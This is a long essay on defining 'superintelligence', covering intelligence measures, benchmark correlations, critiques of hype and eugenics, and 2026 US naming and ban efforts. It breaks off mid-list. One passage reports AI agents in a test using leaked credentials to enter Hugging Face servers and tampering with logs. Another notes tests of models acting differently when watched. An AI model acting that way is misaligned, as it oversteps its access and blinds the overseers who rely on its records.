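One 2026 proposal is to replace the term "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". A faster processor or a larger memory lets a machine do more of the same kind of thinking, much as a crane lifts more than an arm. The argument is that any mind has exactly eight ways to deal with limited resources and conflicting information, and that once it uses all eight well, better equipment can make it more capable but not more intelligent.

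Bostrom could accept much of this, since a super-equipped mind could count as a speed superintelligence. The disagreement is about quality superintelligence, which is supposed to be better at thinking in some further way. The argument depends on the list of eight being complete, and its supporters' main evidence is that they can't imagine a ninth. This is weak evidence, since elephants presumably couldn't have imagined grammar.

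Supporters also say that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. Even if that is true, an explanation that takes years to read, like the first version of the Riemann proof, would not help someone who has to decide this week whether to trust an AI's advice.

### Three reasonable doctors

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) find that decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, provides only a very limited ranking of intelligence. The theory rules out dominated actions, for which some alternative is at least as good in every possible situation and better in at least one. It doesn't identify a best way to choose among the remaining actions.

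Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has one of two illnesses but can't tell which. The table shows how well the patient would do under each treatment, out of 100.

| Treatment | If the patient has illness 1 | If the patient has illness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 70 | 45 |
| R | 50 | 50 |
| S | 40 | 40 |

Nobody should choose S, because R is better in both cases. The other choices depend on the doctor's rule:

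- A Bayesian doctor assigns probabilities and picks the best average. If illness 1 has an 80% chance, P averages 80, Q 65 and R 50, so the doctor chooses P.
- A doctor who follows the maximin rule wants the best worst case, and chooses R, which never does worse than 50.
- A doctor who follows the minimax-regret rule wants to avoid falling far short of what would have been best in hindsight. P and R could each fall 50 points short, but Q at most 30, so this doctor chooses Q.

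Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory provides no basis for calling any of these rules more intelligent than the others. It also provides no basis for judging the doctor's aims.

Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence lies in drawing up a realistic set of possibilities, without ruling out too much or too little. Their main example is missing data. If 70% of the patients in a trial report back, and 60% of those have recovered, then the recovery rate for all patients is between 42% and 72%. Recruiting more patients doesn't narrow the range if 30% of them still fail to report. Only a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing patients can narrow it. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI methods will produce better assumptions than people do.

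This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would settle every argument, but a weaker objection to the definition. If a system discovered a new treatment that scored 95 for illness 1 and 60 for illness 2, all three doctors would switch to it. A system that could tell which illness the patient had would do better still, and wouldn't need any of the rules. Dominitz and Manski don't count computing ability alone as intelligence, since an abacus isn't smarter than the person using it, but Bostrom counts whatever improves a system's cognitive performance.

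### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most ambitious attempt at a single scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. It could be a chess game, a job, or one of their own examples, a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. An agent's score is

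$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
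- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment ten bits more complex than another counts about a thousandth as much. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A long polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 counts as wrong on an intelligence test.

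Nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for computing $K$. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including any that might never stop running. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is also impossible to compute. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, say they don't use the score literally.

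The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem, because it can change the ranking even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the only environments are a maze and a market. On one machine, describing the maze takes 3 bits and describing the market takes 6, while on another the lengths are reversed.

| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the market | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
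| Agent X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.022 |
| Agent Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.119 |

Agent X gets the higher intelligence score on the first machine and Agent Y on the second, although neither agent has changed. An agent that did better in both environments would score higher on either machine.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this effect can be extreme. Depending on the machine chosen, AIXI can score close to the minimum and any computable agent can score close to the maximum. Their construction gives a large weight to an environment that never again rewards an agent once it departs from a particular routine. They conclude that the score, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective". The machines in the proof are contrived, and scores based on two ordinary programming languages would probably differ much less, but nobody has found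 a principled way to pick the right machine.

Dominitz and Manski object to Occam's razor itself, because they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* starts from nearly the same informal definition as Legg and Hutter, but argues that general intelligence "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". The mathematics seems to support this, since anyone can produce a single number by choosing weights, but people who prefer other weights have no reason to accept it.

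### Do AI abilities rise together?

If abilities usually rose together, the choice of weights wouldn't matter much in practice. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that something similar is true of AI. Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In simplified notation,

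$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so a model needs results on only four benchmarks to get an ECI. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 88%. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

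A single score summarizes AI models' benchmark results fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks on different subjects as for those on the same subject. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single component accounted for 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks as of July 2026.

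Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. When Zhu adjusted for release dates, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall.

Zhu also used results on eleven benchmarks to predict results on each of four others, which were based on paid work or multi-step tasks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. Using several factors had no advantage with another family of prediction methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between models, and it is unclear how much a few more numbers would add.

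The common factor may be weakening as models specialise. Krakauer found that the main component across four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, far too few to establish a trend.

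Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller second component that mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. At the time, Claude was good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, but the finding raised the question of why AI abilities are correlated. One underlying ability might improve everything, or developers might be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all.

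Benchmark results would look much the same under either explanation, but the forecasts differ. If there is one underlying ability, AI could pass people in most domains at around the same time. If developers have to pay for each improvement separately, AI will pass people gradually, in one domain after another, as Felten expected. Epoch AI thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data was some evidence for the second explanation.

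None of these correlations shows that people and AI belong on the same scale. A single factor could explain nearly all the differences between models even if every model were hopeless at managing staff. In 2026, researchers added human results to an index like Epoch AI's. Most people did almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models did the opposite. One number can't reproduce both results, so the researchers used four. They estimated that the best models of August 2026 had passed every group of humans in scientific knowledge and reasoning but were behind experts at abstract puzzles. The exact placings are uncertain because the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark.

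Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how far apart two minds are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that the gaps between scores on an index like the ECI depend on the assumptions used to build the index, as they do with IQ. The ECI also has no natural zero, so ratios between scores mean nothing, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Wang's "1000x smarter" therefore can't refer to any existing scale of general intelligence. Performance on particular tasks can be measured in usable units. An AI that makes a tenth as many diagnostic errors as the best doctors, or finishes a month's engineering in an hour, greatly exceeds people at that task on any ordinary reading.

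## The charge that the word serves hype and politics

Critics say that companies use "superintelligence" to sell products, that the word makes a risky technology seem inevitable, that it brings religion into engineering, and that the idea behind it descends from eugenics. These complaints don't depend on whether the word has a clear meaning or whether intelligence fits on one scale. Any of them could be fair even if someone built a superintelligence next year.

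### Selling products

Alex Cranz argues in The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) that the people who stand to profit from AI have spent three years on branding that draws attention to its future and away from its present problems. One sign of their success is *Cupertino*, a television drama in which a charming AI character tries to get a company's safety team rehired to prevent an apocalypse. Cranz thinks the show's writers took this picture of AI from Silicon Valley.

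"Superintelligence" suits this kind of branding because it has a strong sense and a weak one. Investors may take the word in Bostrom's sense while the company sells an assistant, as Meta does under the name "personal superintelligence". If anyone complains, the company can reply that it meant only the assistant.

O'Sullivan adds that such talk supports enormous valuations, because the usual measures of a business seem irrelevant if it is about to make humanity's last invention. Suppose a company's existing products make it worth $50 billion, and investors see a 2% chance that it will build a superintelligence worth $20 trillion to its owners. That chance adds $400 billion to the company's value. If investors lower their estimate to 1%, the added value falls to $200 billion, and they could not tell from the company's accounts which estimate was right.

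Much of what people say about superintelligence would make bad advertising, though. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone, and Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research.

Critics answer that calling a product dangerous enough to destroy civilisation also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. Cranz accuses AI's makers of begging politicians to regulate them while fighting any effort to stop development. A commercial motive could explain warnings from people who sell AI, but not from people who sell none and want the sellers to shut down. The charge therefore applies to particular companies, and a critic has to support it with what each company said and sold.

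Going back to "artificial intelligence" wouldn't avoid the problem. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, explains that the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues used that name in a 1955 funding request for a summer workshop. McCarthy chose it largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, the leading approach at the time. Although the name also began partly as branding, it became an ordinary technical term.

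Avoiding the word can also help the companies. Several have said they are trying to build superintelligence. A journalist who describes this as work on "advanced software" makes the goal sound more modest than it is, and readers may not think to ask whether anyone should pursue it. It would be better to quote the company and ask how it would know it had succeeded.

### Making it seem inevitable

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the word also gives power to the people who build AI. When people talk about AI, then AGI, then superintelligence, each seems to be the next step, and they stop asking whether anyone should take it. Forecasts that AGI is five to twenty years away strengthen the effect. The date is near enough to justify huge investments now, but far enough away to postpone accountability. Money and researchers move to the companies in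 the race, other kinds of AI research get less of both, and the forecast starts to come true because people acted on it. The companies also present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to handle the danger.

One of his main examples is OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. O'Sullivan concludes that OpenAI's talk of saving humanity gave way as soon as it conflicted with its backers' interests. The episode is good evidence about who held power at OpenAI but weaker evidence about the effect of the word "superintelligence", because staff and investors might have fought just as hard for a successful chief executive at a car company.

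Bostrom's definition doesn't imply that superintelligence will ever exist. People also need a name for something if they want to forbid it. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had achieved it, and naming it didn't make it inevitable. O'Sullivan's complaint is fair when executives describe the technology as unstoppable, but they could do that whatever it was called.

O'Sullivan also points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates. But he was writing in December 2025, and within a year a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That result makes the forecasts much harder to dismiss as a way of raising money.

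#### Attention to present harms

His most serious complaint is that talk of future machines distracts from the people AI already harms. He mentions warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and poorly paid moderators who look at violent and abusive material so AI systems can learn to filter it. Governments could help both groups without settling any question about superintelligence.

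Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. So the public doesn't seem to have a fixed amount of concern to divide between the two. But the experiments can't show how governments divide their fixed budgets and limited time.

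#### Other metaphors

Sinha thinks most of the vocabulary of AI misleads people and so misdirects the law. For example, when a chatbot invents a court case, companies and journalists say that it "hallucinated", which suggests that it normally perceives the truth. According to Sinha, a language model has no concept of truth and does the same thing when it gets a fact right as when it makes one up. This goes too far, because researchers have found patterns inside language models that differ between true and false statements. But Sinha is right that the metaphor could make people careless, since someone who thinks of errors as rare lapses will probably check too few answers.

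Sinha also objects to dramatic descriptions of an incident in which AI agents got past the barriers around a test. The agents used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with logs. Journalists wrote about "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency". Such phrases make the agents sound like escaped prisoners, and readers may forget to ask who ran the test and why it was so badly contained. But the incident is alarming even when described plainly. Nearly six weeks after Sinha's article, Cranz was still treating a model breaking out of containment as a future possibility.

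### Science fiction and religion

Maciej Cegłowski argues in his talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) that belief in superintelligence is "a form of religion". In his account, believers imagine building an equivalent of God instead of starting with one, so even committed atheists can take part. The AI they imagine knows everything and can do anything, and it will either save people or have them at its mercy. Believers feel that they must act at once, and they need money. Cegłowski counts four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal, including medical nanotechnology and copying their brains into a computer.

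The comparison remains popular. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk ten years later. An essay in Just Tech finds a similar pattern in the work of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, where upheaval comes before a technological paradise, much as it does in Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world.

Cegłowski thinks an idea should be judged by the people who hold it as well as by its arguments. If strangers in robes came to the door and made a brilliant case that a UFO was on its way, he thinks their listener should still pay attention to the robes. He sees grandiosity and a taste for outlandish conclusions among people who worry about superintelligence, and takes these as reasons to be wary.

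Yet he opens the talk with a story that supports the opposite method. In 1945 physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea must have sounded like a prophecy of doom, but they settled the question with calculations, and nobody could have settled it by studying their personalities. The record of failed doomsday predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of human extinction that came true.

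Cegłowski's comparison of AI risk to string theory was fair when he spoke, because both were fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the day. Since then, evaluators have tested whether models can break into networks and whether they behave differently when there are signs that someone is watching. People can now give up particular beliefs about AI when the evidence goes against them, as Bostrom did when AI turned out more human-like than he had expected.

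An origin in fiction doesn't make an idea false either. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, 31 years before anyone used one, and the physicist Leo Szilard had read the novel before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fiction is more likely to mislead people about details, because stories need villains and heroes. Cegłowski doesn't want people to stop imagining the future, and he recommends better science fiction, particularly by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem.

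#### A Catholic objection

Cegłowski thinks people who talk about superintelligence are too religious. *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"* (Sammons, 2026), an article in the Catholic publication Crisis Magazine, objects on religious grounds to President Trump's proposal to rename AI. Sammons argues that a name should reflect what a thing is. In his view, AI only mimics human intelligence, so "artificial" describes it accurately, while "super" implies that it has real intelligence of a superior kind. He adds that in Scripture God alone renames people, as when Abram became Abraham, and that no human has the power to rename such an important technology.

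The biblical claim isn't quite right, because Pharaoh renames Joseph in Genesis and a Babylonian official renames Daniel. But Pharaoh and the official were renaming people under their control, which if anything supports Sammons's unease about rulers who choose names.

Sammons's main argument depends on what "artificial" means. Artificial light is real light, but an artificial flower isn't a real flower, and he thinks artificial intelligence is like the flower. He may be right about understanding or consciousness. But Bostrom's definition concerns only performance, and a proof can be valid even if its author doesn't understand it. The objection works better against the government's name, which covers many systems that don't outperform anyone.

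Other religious Americans had complained even earlier. According to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026), in September Trump changed an online poll about a new name for AI after one option, which apparently included the word "supreme", angered some of his religious followers. So critics like Cegłowski aren't the only people who hear something religious in such names.

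### Transhumanism and eugenics

Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to extend their lives and abilities far beyond present limits. Bostrom helped found an international transhumanist association in 1998, and many early writers on superintelligence belonged to the same circles. Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to share some of these views, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the ideals behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted further back, in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.

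Gebru and Torres's acronym "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope for space settlement and new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community founded by Yudkowsky, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres think that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its leaders use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

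Some of the historical links to eugenics are clear. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In the United States, officials used intelligence tests to help decide whom to sterilise. Bostrom's book also discusses selecting embryos for intelligence as one possible route to superintelligence, so the connection involves ideas as well as personal ties.

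Critics also cite an email about race and intelligence that Bostrom sent in the 1990s, which Al-Sibai calls "very racist". It became public in 2023, and Bostrom apologised and repudiated it. The email is relevant to what people think of Bostrom, but not to whether a machine could outperform humans, and his definition of superintelligence doesn't rank groups of people.

#### Replies to Gebru and Torres

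Brennan accepts that the seven movements share some assumptions, for instance that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future. The label may therefore help an outsider follow arguments in Silicon Valley. But Brennan says Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both count as TESCREALists, yet Yudkowsky thinks building AI will kill people and Andreessen thinks delaying it will.

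Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants, even though the two hold opposite views of transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who expected AI to cause human extinction within 30 years would make preventing it a priority, whatever their philosophy.

An idea's history doesn't determine whether it is true or useful. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation partly to study heredity. Researchers now use correlation to find racial bias in algorithms.

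The bad history of intelligence testing can still help people find mistakes. Early testers often took the skills of their own class for intelligence in general. Anyone who lists "domains of interest" could make a similar mistake, for example by including mathematics and programming but leaving out the care of elderly people. This line of criticism continues in *Disabling Intelligences* (Quinn, 2026), an admiring review of a book about AI and the legacy of eugenics.

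Some people in the movements concede part of the critics' case. In the discussion of *Conspiracy theories left futurism and the attack on TESCREAL*, one sympathiser says that Gebru and Torres sometimes make false or misleading statements, but also thinks it is a real problem if the movement's best moral theories seem to justify atrocities in hypothetical cases and unacceptable risks in reality.

Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system that supposedly knows everything. Their advice is similar to the argument for capability descriptions, and a reader could accept the advice without accepting their account of the history.

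### Does wording change what people believe?

Much of this dispute depends on the assumption that a system's name changes what people believe about it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) by describing the same system under different names. In one experiment, 622 people read about an employee. In some versions the system judged the employee's work from recordings of customer calls, and in others it told the employee which machine part to check. Each person saw one task and one name, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system to do the task well. A comparison group read about a human manager.

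| Name in the description | Trust in judging Chris's work | Trust in assigning a part to check |
|---|---|---|
| Manager (human) | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

For judging employees, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence", a difference of nearly one standard deviation, which is large for a change of name. For assigning maintenance, "artificial intelligence" scored 0.34 points higher, but that difference could easily be chance. No name was best for every purpose, and the task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for maintenance than for judging employees.

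A separate experiment with 397 people is more relevant to the dispute over "super". Participants who read "artificial intelligence" thought of something more human-like than those who read "computer". But when Langer and colleagues asked whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the answers did not differ significantly across the ten names used for it. The researchers suspect that the direct comparison led people to think of every system as "not a human". "Superintelligence" usually implies a comparison with humans, so it might have a different effect.

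A larger and more recent experiment found much less effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States who read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. The human-like wording had little or no immediate effect on their views.

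Another 97 participants read articles warning of AI's dangers, and their views changed substantially. An article's claims about AI therefore affected readers' views much more than language that made AI sound human. Hou and colleagues add that small effects might still build up over years of reading.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Langer's participants had only a few sentences, so the name was a large part of what they knew, while Hou's had several pages of explanation. If this explains the difference, the word "superintelligence" would shape opinion most in headlines, slogans and short survey questions, and much less in a long book or a careful report.

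Charles (2026), in *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*, reports that people in every US state still searched for "artificial intelligence" more than "super intelligence" in November 2026. Such data show how often people use the new name, but not what they believe. Someone could dislike the name, never search for it and still come to think of AI as more powerful after hearing it on the news.

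No published experiment appears to have compared "superintelligence" with other names for the same system. Researchers could do this cheaply by giving everyone the same short description of a current model, but calling it "artificial intelligence", "superintelligence" or "a very capable computer program" for different groups. They could then ask whether the company that made it was a good investment, whether anyone could stop the technology and whether its makers should help write the rules. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, less than a third of the largest that Langer and colleagues found, would take about 175 people for each name. If "superintelligence" made the company seem a better investment but the technology no harder to stop, that would support Cranz's charge and count against O'Sullivan's.

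## What happened when governments had to define the word

A law about superintelligence needs to define the word so that officials, companies and judges can work out which systems it covers. In September 2026, American politicians produced two definitions within a week. President Trump wanted a grander name for AI in general, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence before anyone built it. Trump's definition sets no threshold, and Sanders and Casar's sets a much lower one than Bostrom's.

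### The executive order

Trump tried out the name at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first option won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The copy he posted online also had the signatures of six technology executives, including Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei. Two years earlier, Amodei had preferred the term "powerful AI".

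*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes passages from the order. In the order, Trump argues that modern systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that the most advanced ones do more than imitate or automate separate parts of human thinking. The first claim is doubtful, because in their 1955 proposal McCarthy and his colleagues hoped to find out how a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and they listed self-improving machines as a topic. The second claim is reasonable for a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis with one person's guidance.

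The order directs federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They don't have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants, and only Congress can change the wording of a statute.

The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that an existing law, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, gives artificial intelligence. It means a machine-based system that can pursue goals set by people by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence a real or virtual environment. Under the section, such systems take in information about an environment, automatically turn it into a model and use the model to suggest options.

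#### A teapot and some cups

Very simple software fits this description. Suppose a kitchen shop's website counts which products people buy together. Of the 400 customers who have bought a teapot, 120 also bought cups, 60 bought tea and 10 bought a toaster. When the next customer puts a teapot in the basket, the program shows a picture of cups.

The program runs on a machine and has an objective set by the shop's owner, to sell more. It automatically turns sales records into a model, which is only a table of counts, and then makes a recommendation that changes what the customer sees. The section doesn't specify how sophisticated a model has to be, although a lawyer might argue that counting is too crude to qualify. The program therefore appears to be Super Intelligence under the order, even though any shop assistant could make a better recommendation by asking whether the customer already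 owned cups.

Online shops were using more elaborate versions of this program in the 1990s. The legal definition dates from 1 January 2021, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site. By the order's definition, then, the United States had Super Intelligence long before ChatGPT.

Trump's reasons for the new name concern "today's frontier systems", but his definition covers everything from those systems down to the teapot program. His reasons don't explain why a spam filter should be renamed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has adopted the new name, avoids this mismatch by using a narrower definition. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (Hammond, 2026), he keeps "artificial intelligence" as the umbrella term for language models, chess engines and spam filters. He reserves "Super Intelligence" for persistent,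 goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways and may soon surpass people at everything.

Hammond's version at least requires a system to outperform somebody. It still requires much less than Bostrom's, since "several ways" could mean just mathematics and hacking. But it also requires a superintelligence to have goals, which Bostrom's definition does not.

The US order's definition is also narrower than Bostrom's in one respect, because it covers only machines. Bostrom wrote "any intellect", so his definition would include a person whose brain had been improved until they far outperformed everyone else.

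### The sixty-day deadline

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline fell on 28 November. He doesn't appear to have published a proposal by 6 December, when Giella still gave the order's borrowed definition as the current one. Kratsios may have sent the president a draft privately.

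Any definition he chose would have caused difficulties. He could propose keeping the old definition under the new name, but that would change only the wording of many laws. A definition limited to the most capable systems would fit the order's reasons better. But if it replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law, those laws would no longer cover simpler programs, including ones that score job applicants or flag people for fraud investigations. Congress could avoid that by keeping both terms with different meanings. It would then have to decide how capable a system must be to count as SI, a question researchers have disputed since 2014.

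In the meantime organisations have to work with two vocabularies. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that federal documents may use "SI" while state laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires use "AI", and that the two terms may not always cover the same systems. Suppose a federal agency asks the company that sells the teapot program whether its product contains Super Intelligence. If the company answers no, that is true in ordinary English but false under the order. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that federal language could also drift from international technical standards.

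### California, Congress and the agencies

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day. His executive order of 30 September directs state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses. Giella writes that it directly contradicts Trump's order. The policies do conflict, but officials can obey both orders because Newsom's applies to state agencies and Trump's to federal ones. The burden falls on people who deal with both governments, such as a company in Los Angeles that might describe the same program as AI to the state and as SI to a federal agency.

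Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected more to how broadly the new name applied than to the word itself. On 1 December he guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect the Democrats to take control of Congress in January, so a bill to write Trump's definition into law would probably fail.

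Lieu's usage is much closer to Bostrom's, but it would need work before legislators could put it in a statute. He doesn't say where the high bar is, and "close to" would include systems below it. He also mentions only large language models, so a superintelligence that worked differently wouldn't count.

Federal agencies have mostly complied with the order, though unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, changed its website the next day. Its topic page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). A new White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, applies the name to policies that Trump announced well before he adopted it, such as a November 2025 programme to use AI in science.

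Other agencies use both terms on the same page. Giella found that the State Department describes Pax Silica, an AI supply chain agreement, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. When the Department of Energy announced 12 research projects to advance Super Intelligence, half of them had "AI" in their names. On 8 October, Trump described people who still said "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy" while the White House was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

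Both terms are still in use, partly because large organisations take time to change their terminology. This causes little confusion because the two mean the same thing under the order. The mixed use also suggests that the new term adds nothing for the officials who have to use it. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, a mild form of the complaint about hype.

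The order could cause more trouble if the government ever wanted to discuss superintelligence in the older sense. "Super Intelligence" now means all AI in official correspondence, so a diplomat writing to propose a treaty against superintelligence would need another term for it.

### Defining superintelligence in order to ban it

A ban needs a more careful definition than a new name does, because people can go to prison for breaking it. The most prominent call for a ban on superintelligence came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed its statement. A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes the statement's central demand that nobody develop superintelligence until there is "broad scientific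 consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

The institute described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition and clearer about whom the AI is compared with, although "all humans" could still mean each person separately or everyone working together. The statement didn't need to settle such details because it was meant to show how many people opposed building something far beyond human ability, and a signatory could oppose that without knowing exactly where it began. The statement includes a condition for lifting the ban but names nobody to decide whether the ban covers a particular system.

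Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September, six days before Trump signed his order. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), gives two ways for a system to qualify:

1. It can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
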